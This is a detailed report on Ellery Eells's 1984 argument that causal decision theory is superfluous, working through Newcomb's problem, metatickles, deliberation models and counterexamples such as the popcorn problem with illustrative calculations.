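# Ellery Eells's 1984 argument that causal decision theory is superfluous

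## Newcomb's problem and Eells's argument at the 1984 symposium

Evidential decision theory and causal decision theory are two accounts of how a rational person chooses when she does not know what will follow from her choice. Both recommend the act with the highest expected value, which is the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. They differ over which probabilities to use. Evidential decision theorists use the probability of each state of the world given the act, so anything the act is evidence for can raise or lower its expected value. Causal decision theorists use the probabilities of states that the act cannot influence, so only the act's effects count for or against it. The two rules usually agree, but they seem to disagree when an act is evidence for a state that it does not cause. Philosophers call such decisions Newcomb-type problems.

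In 1984 the Philosophy of Science Association held a symposium on causal decision theory at its biennial meeting. The principal speaker, Ellery Eells of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, defended the evidential theory, and Teddy Seidenfeld and William Harper commented. Eells's paper, *Causal Decision Theory*, and the two commentaries appeared in 1985 in the second volume of the proceedings, *PSA 1984*. Eells held that a person who knows her own beliefs, desires and reasoning will reach the causal theorists' answer using the evidential theory. He added that she needs the same self-knowledge to choose well using the causal theory.

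### The problem and the two formulas

The physicist William Newcomb formulated Newcomb's problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. In the version that opens Eells's *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982), an agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. She has enormous confidence in the predictions of a being who has already determined what the opaque box contains. He put the million in it if he predicted that she would take only that box, and left it empty if he predicted that she would take both.

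| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque box alone | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In either column, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. The predictor has already acted, and nothing the agent does now can change what is in the boxes. By the principle of dominance, if one act does better in every state and the agent's choice has no effect on which state obtains, she should perform that act, which here is taking both boxes. Yet she will very probably find the million if she takes only the opaque box, and will very probably find that box empty if she takes both.

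Let S1 be the state in which the million is in the opaque box and S2 the state in which the box is empty. Let D(S & A) be the desirability of the outcome when the agent performs act A in state S, which here is just the sum in dollars. The evidential expected value of an act is

V(A) = P(S1 | A) · D(S1 & A) + P(S2 | A) · D(S2 & A),

where P(S1 | A) stands for the probability of S1 given A. The causal expected value is

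U(A) = P(S1) · D(S1 & A) + P(S2) · D(S2 & A).

The second formula works only if the agent cannot influence the states, just as she cannot influence the contents of the box. But some acts do influence what matters, as studying influences whether a student passes an exam. For these cases, David Lewis defined each state as a complete hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend on her acts. The description of the state then includes the act's causal powers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* presents Lewis's version of the theory alongside several others.

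In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger (2023) applies the first formula with the probability of the million set at 9/10 given one box and 1/10 given two. V is then $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for two, so the evidential rule favours one box. The causal formula always favours two boxes by $1,000, because whatever probability p the agent gives to the million, one box is worth 1,000,000p dollars and two boxes are worth 1,000,000p + 1,000.

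The conflict arises even with a poor predictor. With these payoffs, V is higher for taking one box whenever the probability of the million given one box exceeds its probability given two by more than 0.001. A predictor who is equally reliable about both acts and right 50.1 percent of the time meets this condition. An evidential decision theorist who wants to recommend two boxes therefore has to remove almost all of the correlation between act and prediction, and Eells set out to do this.

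### Where the speakers stood

By 1984 most philosophers who favoured two boxes thought the evidential formula was wrong. Robert Stalnaker had proposed a causal replacement in a letter to Lewis in 1972, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed it in print in 1978. They called V a measure of an act's value as news and U a measure of its efficacy. Harper therefore came to the symposium as a founder of the theory under discussion.

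Eells agreed with Harper's choice but rejected the reason for it. He had written in 1982 that taking both boxes is correct, and that this is no reason to give up the evidential rule of maximizing conditional expected utility. He was also concerned with less fantastic cases that other philosophers had built with the same structure. In these, he observed, almost everyone agrees that the counterpart of taking both boxes is right. In the medical cases, a condition and an attractive habit have a common cause, and the habit does no harm in itself. The evidential rule seems to advise giving up the habit to avoid a bad sign. A defender of the rule can dismiss a puzzle about a miraculous predictor, but this advice is harder to accept.

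Eells's position was uncommon. Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, arranged the replies to Newcomb-type problems on a spectrum. Near one end are evidential theorists who simply take one box, a response he called stonewalling, and at the other are those who think only causal decision theory can get every case right. Eells stood between them because he claimed that evidential theory, unrevised, already gives the causal theorist's answer when an ideal agent applies it properly.

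According to Armendt (1988), *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, Harper's comments accepted much of Eells's argument. Harper agreed with Eells about the right choice in another problem, with more than two options, that Eells had raised against the causal theory. But he disagreed about the remedy, proposing to keep the causal theory and add a test for ratifiable acts, which are acts that still look at least as good as every alternative when the agent is supposed to have decided on them. Seidenfeld disagreed with both men about Newcomb's problem and defended taking only one box.

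### From tickles to metatickles

Eells's argument grew out of an earlier, simpler idea about the medical cases. Suppose the common cause gives people a noticeable urge towards the habit. An agent who feels the urge already has evidence that she has the cause. Indulging the urge gives her no further evidence about her health, so she may as well enjoy the habit. Philosophers call a felt sign like this a tickle. Huttegger gives a version for Newcomb's problem in which the agent's little finger tickles if and only if the million is in the box. Once she has noticed whether her finger tickles, her choice is no longer evidence about the contents.

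The general notion is screening off. A fact T screens off an act A from a state S if

P(S | A & T) = P(S | T),

so that to someone who already knows T the act gives no further evidence about S. When T screens off every act from every state, and the agent knows T, the conditional probabilities in the formula for V equal the probabilities in the formula for U. The two theories then assign the same values and cannot disagree.

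A tickle isn't guaranteed, because a common cause might shape what people do without producing any feeling. Eells therefore looked for a sign that a rational agent always has, and he found it in her own beliefs and desires. A fact about these that serves the same purpose as a tickle is a metatickle. Eells reasons from the predictor's success that something about the agent allows the predictor to forecast her choice, and that it is reasonable to treat this as a common cause of the forecast and the choice. In a passage from the 1982 book (p. 139) that Huttegger quotes, Eells assumes that the common cause leads a rational person to act "by causing him to have such beliefs and desires" that the act comes out best on a rational evaluation. He also assumes that the agent believes this about herself.

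The argument works if two conditions hold, where C is the common cause and R is a full description of the agent's relevant beliefs and desires. The first is that C affects her act only through R, so once she knows R, the act gives her no further evidence about C. The second is that the act is linked to the contents of the box only through C. Given both conditions, once she knows R, the act gives her no further evidence about the contents either, so P(S | A & R) = P(S | R). If she knows R, she is in the same position as someone who has felt the tickle, and by the evidential rule she should take both boxes.

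The argument does not depend on how C produces R. C could be a gene, an upbringing or a brain state that the predictor has scanned. This generality is the argument's main attraction, but it requires a strong assumption about the agent. Armendt lists among the key ideas of the defence that a rational agent's choices depend only on her beliefs, desires and rational deliberation, that she knows this, and that she is sufficiently aware of all three. He doubted that either the dependence or the awareness is an obvious principle of practical rationality. His doubt seems fair, because people often find out what they wanted by seeing what they did, and for them the act still provides new information. The defence must also assume that slips, which are failures to perform the chosen act, do not restore the correlation.

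### A worked illustration

The numbers in this example are invented for this report. Suppose the agent is in one of two states of belief and desire, R1 or R2, and gives each a probability of 0.5 before she examines herself. The million is present with probability 0.9 if she is in R1 and 0.1 if she is in R2. She takes one box with probability 0.95 in R1 and 0.05 in R2. Within each state, her act and the contents of the box are independent.

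Before she knows her state, her act is evidence about it. Taking one box would raise the probability of R1 from 0.5 to 0.95, and the probability of the million would then be

0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86.

Taking two boxes would lower the probability of R1 to 0.05, and the probability of the million would be

0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.14.

Taking one box is therefore worth $860,000 on the evidential formula, and taking both is worth $140,000 plus the certain $1,000, or $141,000, so an agent who follows the evidential rule takes one box.

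Once she finds out which state she is in, taking two boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one. In R1, the probability of the million is 0.9 whatever she does, so one box is worth $900,000 and two are worth $901,000. In R2, the figures are $100,000 and $101,000. Since she would take two boxes in either state, she does not need to know in advance which one she will discover. The causal formula gives the same choice before she finds out. With the overall probability of the million at 0.5, one box is worth $500,000 and two are worth $501,000.

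The example also shows a tension in the argument. Eells assumes that people in R1 mostly take one box because a rational evaluation in light of R1 favours it. But an agent who knows she is in R1 and applies the evidential rule finds that taking two boxes is better. So either the figure of 0.95 describes people who chose without knowing they were in R1, or R1 changes as the agent learns about it. Huttegger similarly asks whether the beliefs and desires that make up the metatickle are the ones the agent starts with or ones that arise while she deliberates. He regards the loose treatment of deliberation as the most glaring gap in the defence.

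### The course of the paper and the word "superfluous"

According to its abstract, Eells's 1985 paper briefly describes the two theories and the apparent counterexamples to the evidential one, then discusses three kinds of metatickle defence. Eells finds weaknesses in all three, though one seems stronger than the others. He then argues that neither the weaknesses of the best defence nor the intricacy of metatickle analysis gives causal decision theory an advantage, because an example shows that that theory "also stands in need of a metatickle defense."

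Eells does not name the three kinds in his abstract. His writings of these years contain several forms of the defence, which may not be the three he compared at the symposium. The 1982 form is set out above. Sobel describes another, in which the agent calculates the values of her acts, leans towards one, and recalculates in light of that leaning until her probabilities and inclinations settle. Eells maintained that by then her acts would no longer be evidence for anything she believed they could not affect. *Common causes and decision theory* (1986), by Eells and Elliott Sober, contains a third form. The 1982 defence had assumed that the common cause forms a conjunctive fork with its two effects, which requires the effects to be independent of each other once one knows whether the cause is present. Eells and Sober dropped that assumption and based their case on the nature of rational deliberation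 instead of the nature of causality. In *Defenses and conservative revisions of evidential decision theories* (1988), Sobel spoke of a first and a second argument and thought that an objection to the first made the second welcome.

Eells's main thesis, in a sentence that Sobel quotes from the paper, is that if a decision maker suitably monitors her own deliberation, "then evidential decision theory will deliver correct prescriptions." He also granted that a decision theory should ideally apply to less sophisticated agents, who may not monitor themselves at all. Taken alone, that concession would favour the causal theory, which seems to require no such self-knowledge. Eells replies in the final step of the paper that if the causal theory misleads an agent who fails to attend to her own deliberation, then the need for attention is a problem for both theories and gives no reason to prefer either.

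The word "superfluous" comes from Armendt, who defended causal decision theory at the association's 1988 meeting. He described a criticism that the theory is superfluous because it does no better than the evidential theory in the problems that matter, and he named Eells's 1982 book, the 1985 paper and the 1986 article with Sober as the most thorough defence of that view. The label fits the book best. In it, Eells set out to show that the evidential rule gives correct prescriptions, both in the alleged counterexamples and in general, and that causal decision theory gives the same ones. If he was right, the causal theory adds nothing to the evidential rule's guidance on what a decision maker should do.

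The 1985 abstract makes a more guarded, comparative claim. A reader could accept that both theories need metatickles and still think that one needs them less often or gains more from them. The comparative claim could also hold even if the evidential theory failed in some case, provided that the causal theory did no better overall. But a single problem in which only the causal theory recommends the right choice would refute the claim that causal decision theory is superfluous.

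### Seidenfeld's case for one box

Eells and Harper argued about which theory should get credit for recommending two boxes, but neither questioned the recommendation itself. Seidenfeld did, using the case of an infallible predictor, for whom the probability of the million is 1 given one box and 0 given two. A metatickle can't change these probabilities, because if there is no chance that the agent takes one box and finds it empty, there is no chance that she does so while having particular beliefs and desires. As long as she regards both acts as possible, taking one box is still worth $1,000,000 and taking two is worth $1,000, however well she knows herself.

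A metatickle could screen off her act from the prediction here only by making her certain which act she will perform. The probability of the million given the other act would then be undefined, because the usual definition of conditional probability would require dividing by zero. A fallible predictor raises a milder form of this difficulty. If act and contents are independent within each state of belief and desire, as in the illustration above, the predictor's error rate in a given state is at least the probability of the less likely act in that state. If he errs once in a thousand times overall, her metatickles must on average leave at most one chance in a thousand that she performs the less likely act. As the predictor becomes more accurate, her metatickles must therefore come closer to settling the choice they were supposed to inform.

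Seidenfeld's other consideration was the price a buyer could reasonably pay for the proceeds of a friend's choice. With an infallible predictor, a buyer who knew only what the friend had chosen could reasonably pay up to $1,000,000 if the friend took one box, but no more than $1,000 if the friend took both. Seidenfeld took such facts to support the one-boxer's valuation.

Causal theorists have an answer to each point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the usual reply about perfect prediction, that someone who takes one box is certain to receive the million but would still have done better by taking both. The price of a friend's choice is not a problem for causal theorists either. A buyer cannot affect what is in the box or what the friend has done, so the choice is only evidence for the buyer, and the buyer should pay the same price under either theory. The dispute is over whether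 the friend, who does control the act, should value it as the buyer does. The sale vividly illustrates the evidential standard but gives someone who rejects that standard little reason to adopt it.

The point about infallibility is a bigger problem for Eells than for Harper. Harper could use the causal formula to recommend taking two boxes however accurate the predictor was. Eells wanted the evidential formula to recommend two boxes as well, which it cannot do if the predictor is perfect. He could set that case aside, because in his statement of the problem the agent is extremely confident in the predictor but not certain. He would still need a metatickle strong enough to bring the remaining difference in probability below one in a thousand. That evidence has to come from the agent's own reasoning, and Seidenfeld doubted that carrying out a calculation gives her evidence of the required kind.

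## Can deliberation supply the evidence in Newcomb's problem?

Eells's argument applies to an agent who knows her own beliefs and desires before she acts. His critics asked what the evidential rule recommends to people who lack that knowledge, and whether they can get it by thinking about a choice. The philosopher Brian Skyrms modelled how an agent's probabilities change while she deliberates, and in his model she can get stuck before she reaches Eells's conclusion.

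### Agents who know themselves imperfectly

In *Causal Decision Theory*, David Lewis (1981) accepted that the tickle defence works for fully rational agents, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought a decision theory should serve other agents too. In a passage that Huttegger quotes, Lewis says that a partly rational agent "may very well be in a moderate Newcomb problem", because something besides her beliefs and desires may influence her choice, or because she may be unable to tell their strength until she acts. She still has to choose, and Lewis thought it fair to ask whether her partly rational methods would lead her to the right choice.

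The earlier example with two states of belief and desire, R1 and R2, illustrates how much self-knowledge the evidential rule requires. Suppose the agent examines herself and becomes 80 percent sure that she is in R1. Her act is still evidence about which state she is in. On the evidential formula, one box is worth about $890,000 and two about $240,000, so she takes one. With these figures, she would have to be about 99.993 percent sure of her state before the rule favoured two boxes.

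Eells took this objection seriously, as his concession about less sophisticated agents shows. Sobel reports that Eells suggested the same concern might partly explain why Richard Jeffrey, who developed the standard form of evidential theory in *The Logic of Decision*, endorsed a ratifiability test for a time.

Huttegger replies to Lewis that one could make the same complaint about any normative theory. To use the causal theory, an agent must identify and weigh all the relevant causal relationships, which she may also be unable to do. He proposes to compare the two theories at their best and to treat who can use them as a separate question. He also borrows Robert Stalnaker's point that people with unconscious beliefs can have unconscious beliefs about those beliefs. An agent may therefore have access to her own attitudes without being able to put them into words.

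This is a reasonable way to compare theories in general, but it supports the evidential theory less in Newcomb's problem. An agent following the causal theory needs to know only that she can't change what is in the box, whereas one following the evidential theory needs nearly complete knowledge of her own mind to get the same advice. Stalnaker's point doesn't remove this difference, because a belief about one's own beliefs can be wrong as well as unconscious.

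### Calculation and self-prediction

Even an ideal agent needs a source of self-knowledge, and Eells held that deliberation provides it. Seidenfeld raised two objections to this in his 1984 comments.

One objection was that a calculation gives a coherent agent no new evidence. A coherent agent's probabilities obey the laws of probability, so she gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1. In Seidenfeld's example, an ordinary person can learn the next digit of the square root of 2 by working it out, but a coherent agent is already certain of it. The expected value of an act is also a mathematical consequence of the agent's probabilities and desires. If she knows those, working out the value tells her nothing new, and if she doesn't, she can't learn them by arithmetic.

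A defender of Eells could reply, correctly, that real people learn by calculating. But the defence is supposed to describe an ideally rational agent, and this reply gives up part of that ideal. The defender would then also have to explain how someone who is not fully coherent should revise her probabilities as she thinks.

Seidenfeld also objected that an agent who can predict her own choice seems to have no choice left. The evidential theorist can't avoid the issue by refusing to assign probabilities to her own acts, because in Jeffrey's system, as Sobel notes, the probability of a state given an act is the probability of both divided by the probability of the act. Philosophers still dispute whether a deliberating agent can have probabilities for her own acts. Huttegger sets the dispute aside and assumes that she can.

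In *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, Skyrms (1990) later considers an agent who knows that she will finally choose whichever act has the highest causal expected value, and who knows which act she would choose after anything she might learn. Skyrms proves that she must already be certain of choosing a ratifiable act. In Newcomb's problem with an infallible predictor, only taking two boxes is ratifiable, so she must give it a probability of 1 before she deliberates. The evidential value of taking one box is then undefined, and the evidential and causal rules no longer conflict.

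This does little to help Eells, because Skyrms assumes from the start that the agent follows the causal rule. It also supports Seidenfeld's worry, since the conflict goes away only because the agent has nothing left to decide. In some other problems no act is ratifiable, and Skyrms points out that an agent facing one cannot consistently have all of this self-knowledge.

### Skyrms's model of deliberation

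The defence may not require the agent to know herself completely at the start, provided she learns enough about herself as she deliberates. Jeffrey had a similar version that did not rely on a common cause. He held that a person acts on the probabilities and desires she has at the end of deliberation, by which time her act should give her no further evidence about the state. Neither he nor Eells had explained in detail how she reaches that point. Skyrms published a model of the process in 1982.

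Let p be the agent's current probability that she will end up taking both boxes. Let the gap be the probability of the million given one box minus its probability given two. The gap measures how much her act would tell her about the contents. With the standard payoffs,

V(one box) − V(two boxes) = 1,000,000 × gap − 1,000,

so, as before, the acts tie when the gap is 0.001.

In Skyrms's model, p rises when taking two boxes has the higher evidential value, falls when taking one box does, and stays the same when the values are equal. In the simplest version, it changes at a rate proportional to the difference between the two values. Huttegger's rationale for this rule is that an agent who treats an act's current value as her best estimate of its final value should become more confident that she will choose the act with the higher current value.

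If the gap never changed, deliberation would lead her to take one box. With the probability of the million fixed at 0.9 given one box and 0.1 given two, the expected payoff of taking one box stays $799,000 higher, and p falls toward zero. The metatickle defence therefore works only if the gap shrinks as she learns about herself. Skyrms modelled this with a gap that varies continuously with p and goes to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. When she is nearly certain what she will do, she knows nearly everything about her inclinations and would learn almost nothing more from the act.

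The following function is this report's own illustration and does not come from Skyrms:

gap = 3.2p(1 − p).

It gives a gap of 0.8 when she is evenly divided, which matches the probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1.

| Probability of two-boxing (p) | Gap | Lead of one box over two | What p does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9999 | 0.00032 | −$680 | Rises toward 1 |
| about 0.9997 | 0.001 | $0 | Stays, but any disturbance moves it away |
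| 0.5 | 0.8 | $799,000 | Falls |
| 0.01 | 0.032 | $30,680 | Falls |
| 0.001 | 0.0032 | $2,197 | Falls |
| about 0.0003 | 0.001 | $0 | Stays, and returns after a disturbance |
| 0.0001 | 0.00032 | −$680 | Rises |

An agent who starts anywhere between the two tie points becomes steadily more inclined to take one box. As she does, the gap shrinks, until at about p = 0.0003 the extra $1,000 exactly offsets the remaining evidence. If she became any surer of taking one box, two boxes would look better and p would rise again. She stops there, about 99.97 percent sure that she will take one box but, in Skyrms's phrase, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". She becomes certain of taking two boxes only if she starts out more than about 99.97 percent sure that she will.

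The exact numbers depend on the function, but the agent can get stuck whenever the gap is continuous, zero at both ends and above 0.001 somewhere in the middle, because it must then pass through 0.001 on each side. Huttegger takes both acts to be arguably permissible at the resting point, whereas the causal theory rules out taking one box. So even if Eells was right that the evidence fades as the agent approaches certainty, she may never get close enough for it to disappear.

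In his 1990 paper, Skyrms proved a more general result about models in which the probabilities of states given acts change continuously and deliberation ends in certainty about some act. Every coherent model of this kind has at least one coherent starting point from which the evidential and causal values do not coincide in the limit.

His proof uses a demon who predicts the agent's act. If the prediction is correct, she gets 1 for act 1 and 2 for act 2. If it is wrong, she gets nothing. She is certain that it is correct. Raising the probability of an error above zero during deliberation would expose her to a sure loss, because a bettor could get from her, for nothing, a bet that pays if the demon errs, and later sell it back to her at a positive price. So the probability of error must stay at zero, and the evidential values of the acts stay at 1 and 2. But if she settles on act 1, the causal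 value of act 2 is zero, because she is then certain that the demon predicted act 1.

Skyrms allowed that this might not be decisive, since a defender could say that the relevant kind of rational agent should never be certain of such a demon. Like Seidenfeld's case of the infallible predictor, the example depends on a possibility with zero probability, so it leaves open what happens with predictors who sometimes err.

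### Eells's reply and the pressure to decide

Eells answered Skyrms in *Metatickles and the Dynamics of Deliberation* (1984). According to Huttegger, Eells kept the assumption that the gap closes as p approaches 0 or 1, but replaced the rule that p follows the act that is currently ahead. In his model, the agent also has an attitude toward how urgently she must act. The sooner she wants to decide, the more she avoids indecision late in deliberation. Eells thought it natural that at the moment of choice her probability of taking two boxes would be "either very close to 1 or very close to 0". He argued that evidential deliberation of this kind ends in taking both boxes.

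The addition is realistic, because a person who has to act can't stay undecided forever. But Huttegger doubts that urgency alone would push her toward two boxes, and the illustration above supports his doubt. At p = 0.0003, the nearest state of certainty is one-boxing, and an agent who only wanted to finish deliberating could settle on that.

Huttegger's main objection is that Eells changed the theory he set out to defend. The evidential formula does not include whether a person rushes or procrastinates. If the outcome depends on this fact about her, the recommendation comes from a new theory that combines evidential values with attitudes to deliberation. Eells could not restore urgency to the formula by counting delay as a loss of value if a minute's delay lowers the value of both acts equally, because the acts would still be tied.

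### Huttegger's model

Huttegger keeps Skyrms's rule for p but changes the assumption about how the evidence fades. In Skyrms's model, the gap depends on p, so when p stops moving, the gap stops shrinking. Huttegger thinks this wrongly treats the end of deliberation as the point at which the agent is certain what she will do. She might finish deliberating while still undecided, yet have learned everything she could learn from her act.

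He therefore lets p vary, along with the probability of the million given one box and its probability given two. The two conditional probabilities always move toward each other, and once they are equal they stay equal. He calls the set of states where they are equal the Eells–Jeffrey manifold. When the agent reaches it, two boxes are worth $1,000 more than one by the evidential formula, and p rises toward 1.

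An invented example shows how this lets the agent escape Skyrms's trap. Suppose the gap starts at 0.8 and halves with each round of thought. For nine rounds, taking one box stays ahead, and she leans further toward it. After the tenth round the gap is about 0.0008, taking two boxes is ahead by about $219, and she starts to lean back toward two. As the gap continues to shrink, that lead grows toward $1,000. She may have been almost certain of taking one box by the tenth round, but p can recover as long as it is above zero.

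Huttegger lets the gap shrink even at a tie because equal values don't show that the agent has nothing left to learn. While her act is still evidence about what is in the box, more thought about her own attitudes may reveal something relevant. He adds that even if the gap did stop shrinking at a tie, the tie would be unstable, because a slight further drop in the gap would put taking both boxes ahead and she would move away from the tie.

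Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, found that deliberation in Newcomb's problem ends in the same choice whatever path the fading takes, though the path does matter for some unstable choices. Khan also notes that Huttegger's model has an advantage over Eells's original argument, because the agent gains self-knowledge by deliberating, whereas Eells assumed she had it.

Still, the model does not answer Seidenfeld's objection about calculation. Huttegger assumes that the gap keeps closing, and much of the conclusion follows from that assumption. He shows that an agent for whom it does keep closing won't get stuck on the way. Whether it closes depends on whether thinking gives her new information, and he grants that sometimes it does not, as when her deliberation goes in circles. The outcome also depends on when she has to act. In the example above, an agent who had to act after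 nine rounds would almost certainly take one box.

Huttegger notes that the result may not hold if the agent thinks the predictor knows more about how she makes decisions than she can discover by reflection. Her act then remains evidence about his prediction, even if she knows all her own beliefs and desires. If that evidence is strong enough, she should still take one box according to the evidential rule. Huttegger sees nothing obviously irrational in the agent's belief about the predictor.

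He says an agent acts with integrity when her choice rests only on her probabilities, her desires and a decision rule she accepts as correct. The reconciliation holds for an agent who believes she acts this way. This condition is close to the premise that Armendt lists first among the key ideas of Eells's defence. Eells had tried to justify part of it in his 1982 book. In a passage that Khan quotes, he said the agent believes that the common cause barely influences how she reasons from her beliefs and desires to an act. He thought she would expect the influence of whatever made her rational, such as her training and genetic make-up, to "be overwhelming".

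That may be a fair assumption about a gene that gives people a taste for a habit. It is harder to grant for Newcomb's predictor, because the agent has to explain his success. If he has scanned her brain, she has some reason to think he picked up influences on her choice that she cannot detect. She doesn't have to rule these out completely, but the gap stays below 0.001 only if she gives them very little weight.

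Huttegger points out that a causal decision theorist who suspects hidden influences on her choice is in the same uncomfortable position. She too believes that something other than her reasons may determine what she does, and he says she may choose correctly for the wrong reasons. But she uses the unconditional probability of the million, so under the causal rule she should still take both boxes.

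## Correlated slips and the popcorn problem

A hidden influence can also act after the agent has chosen, by stopping her from carrying out her choice. She may know her beliefs, desires and decision perfectly and still not know whether she will do what she has decided. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen suggested a case of this kind to Jeffrey, who discussed it in the 1983 edition of *The Logic of Decision*.

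### Van Fraassen's prisoners

Two prisoners must each decide whether to confess, and neither can influence the other. Sobel scores each outcome as minus the number of years the agent spends in prison.

| | Other prisoner confesses | Other prisoner does not |
|---|---|---|
| Agent confesses | −4 | 0 |
| Agent does not confess | −10 | −1 |

Confessing saves the agent six years if the other prisoner confesses and one year if he does not. But the two think alike, so her choice is evidence about his. Eells argues that if she knows her own beliefs and desires, her choice no longer gives her this evidence, and the evidential rule tells her to confess. Van Fraassen added that anything that might stop one prisoner from carrying out a decision would probably affect the other in the same way.

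Suppose that both have decided to confess, and that the agent knows this. If she fails to confess, she has slipped. Let a be the probability that the other prisoner slips given that she does, and assume that he almost never slips when she does not. Then

V(not confessing) = a × (−1) + (1 − a) × (−10) = 9a − 10,

V(confessing) ≈ −4.

Not confessing has the higher evidential value when 9a − 10 is greater than −4, that is, when a is greater than about 2/3. The causal rule still favours confessing, because her slip would not cause his.

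Slips can be very rare and still have this effect. Suppose each prisoner slips ten times in 10,000, and both slip together eight times in 10,000. Then a is 0.8, and not confessing is worth −2.8. If slips were a thousand times rarer and a stayed at 0.8, not confessing would still be worth −2.8, because the formula for V depends on what a failure to confess would indicate, however unlikely that failure is.

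An evidential theorist could try to avoid the problem by rating decisions instead of acts. With these figures, deciding to confess is worth about −4 and deciding not to about −10, which is the right order. But Jeffrey's theory rates acts, and Sobel points out that separating decisions from acts adds a new basic notion to the theory.

Sobel thought the case was possible, and therefore relevant, but not very plausible. Jeffrey's examples of what might come between a decision and an act include a cerebral haemorrhage and a secret dose of a truth drug. It is hard to see why such a thing would happen to one prisoner only if it happened to the other. A fire that empties the building before either prisoner can sign a statement would affect both, but the agent would notice it, and it would then serve as a tickle. The case requires a shared influence that she cannot detect before she acts, such as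 a drug in both prisoners' food.

### Symmetric fallibility

To deal with slips, Eells needed a further assumption about what a rational agent believes. Armendt called it symmetric fallibility. Let A be an act, S the state correlated with it, and R the agent's beliefs and desires. The condition is

P(A & choose not-A | S & R) = P(not-A & choose A | S & R),

and the same equation must hold with not-S in place of S. In words, given the state and her beliefs and desires, she is as likely to slip into an act as to slip out of it.

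The condition works because, within each state, slips into A exactly offset slips out of it, so the probability that she does A equals the probability that she chooses A. Eells's argument already implies that, given R, her choice is independent of the state, so her act must be too.

Suppose that 1,000 agents have a fellow prisoner who confesses, 1,000 have one who does not, and half of each group choose to confess. If five agents in each group slip into confessing and five slip out of it, 500 in each group confess, and an agent's confession is no evidence about what the other prisoner does. The condition fails if, instead, nine agents slip in and one slips out when the other prisoner confesses, and one slips in and nine slip out when he does not. Then 508 agents confess in the first group and 492 in the second, so the probability that the other prisoner confesses is 0.508 if the agent confesses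 and 0.492 if she does not.

That gap of 0.016 is too small to change the evidential rule's advice to the prisoners, though in Newcomb's problem it would be sixteen times the gap required for the rule to favour one box. Van Fraassen's case causes trouble for the prisoners only when the agent is nearly sure that she has decided to confess, because a failure to confess would then almost certainly be a slip. Eells relied on the agent's self-knowledge to remove the correlation between choices, but that self-knowledge makes the correlation between slips matter more.

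The evidential theorist doesn't need exact symmetry. Armendt also gives a weaker condition, that the excess of slips into A over slips out of it is the same whether or not S holds. For an agent who is certain that she has decided to confess, this requires her slips to be independent of the other prisoner's. Armendt knew of no better argument for the weaker condition than for exact symmetry.

Eells and Sober gave the fullest defence of such an assumption in *Common causes and decision theory*. They no longer relied on the 1982 assumption about common causes, but they still assumed that the agent believes the direction of any slip is random with respect to the outcome, given her choice. In a passage that Armendt quotes, they argued that she should regard her problem as one to which standards of rational decision apply. She should not regard it that way if she believes that, whatever she decides,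 something will make her act agree with the correlation.

Eells and Sober conceded that the causal theory may give the right answer when something sometimes enforces the correlation by causing an irrational act. They thought this "poses little threat" to the evidential theory. In their view, the causal theory does better only to the extent that the agent should not be applying standards of rational decision to the problem.

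Armendt accepted that rational choice has little point for someone who will end up performing the same act whatever she decides. But correlated slips can be rare. The prisoner who slips once in 1,000 times carries out the other 999 decisions, so she has good reason to make them well. Armendt also doubted that rational standards can be more or less appropriate in the way Eells and Sober had in mind. Even if they can, he argued, the evidential theory still fails in problems where those standards are appropriate to a considerable degree.

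He made a similar point about influences on choice itself. Suppose an agent believes that space aliens influence her choice in a random 1 percent of the problems she faces. It would be absurd to conclude that decision theory does not apply to the other 99 percent, and because she cannot tell which problems are affected, she cannot exclude any particular one in advance.

Armendt's argument is stronger. In van Fraassen's case, the two values hardly change as slips become rarer, provided a stays the same, so Eells and Sober cannot treat the evidential theory's failure as minor on the grounds that slips are rare. Even an agent who almost never slips can find that not confessing looks better. Huttegger expects the two theories to conflict only when a person believes that she will not be fully effective as an agent, but this prisoner is at least as effective as most people could honestly claim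 to be.

### The popcorn problem

In Sobel's own counterexample, which needs no link between two people's accidents, a woman in a cinema wants popcorn but is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out, so she has decided to stay in her seat. She is also nearly sure that the cinema flashes the word "popcorn" on the screen, too briefly for anyone to notice, when and only when there is popcorn to buy. She considers herself highly suggestible and thinks she will almost certainly not change her mind unless the signal influences her. Her going to buy popcorn would therefore be strong evidence that there is some, but it would not cause there to be any.

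Sobel ranks the outcomes from very good to very bad without giving numbers. The values below are illustrative and are not his.

| | Popcorn | No popcorn |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 10 | −10 |
| Stay | −5 | 0 |

Let the probability of popcorn be 0.05 overall, 0.95 given that she goes and 0.01 given that she stays. The evidential values are

V(go) = 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−10) = 9,

V(stay) = 0.01 × (−5) + 0.99 × 0 = −0.05.

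The causal values use the overall probability of 0.05:

U(go) = 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × (−10) = −9,

U(stay) = 0.05 × (−5) + 0.95 × 0 = −0.25.

If she follows the evidential rule, she goes to the lobby even though she is 95 percent sure there is nothing to buy, whereas she stays in her seat if she follows the causal rule.

For the sake of argument, Sobel granted Eells's claim that deliberation eventually makes an agent's acts independent of states they cannot affect. That independence is enough to settle Newcomb's problem, where taking both boxes is better in either state. In the popcorn problem, however, neither act is best in every state. Going is better if the probability of popcorn is above 0.4, and staying is better if it is below. So even when her acts are no longer evidence about the popcorn, the right choice depends on how probable she then thinks the popcorn is.

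Sobel argued that evidential deliberation would leave her with the wrong probability. Going looks better at the start, so she leans towards it. As she becomes more confident that she will go, she becomes more confident that there is popcorn. The next table shows this effect as her confidence in going rises, if the probabilities of popcorn given each act stay at 0.95 and 0.01.

| Probability that she goes | Probability of popcorn | Causal value of going | Causal value of staying |
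|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.05 | −9.0 | −0.25 |
| 0.41 | 0.40 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | −0.4 | −2.4 |
| 0.99 | 0.94 | 8.8 | −4.7 |

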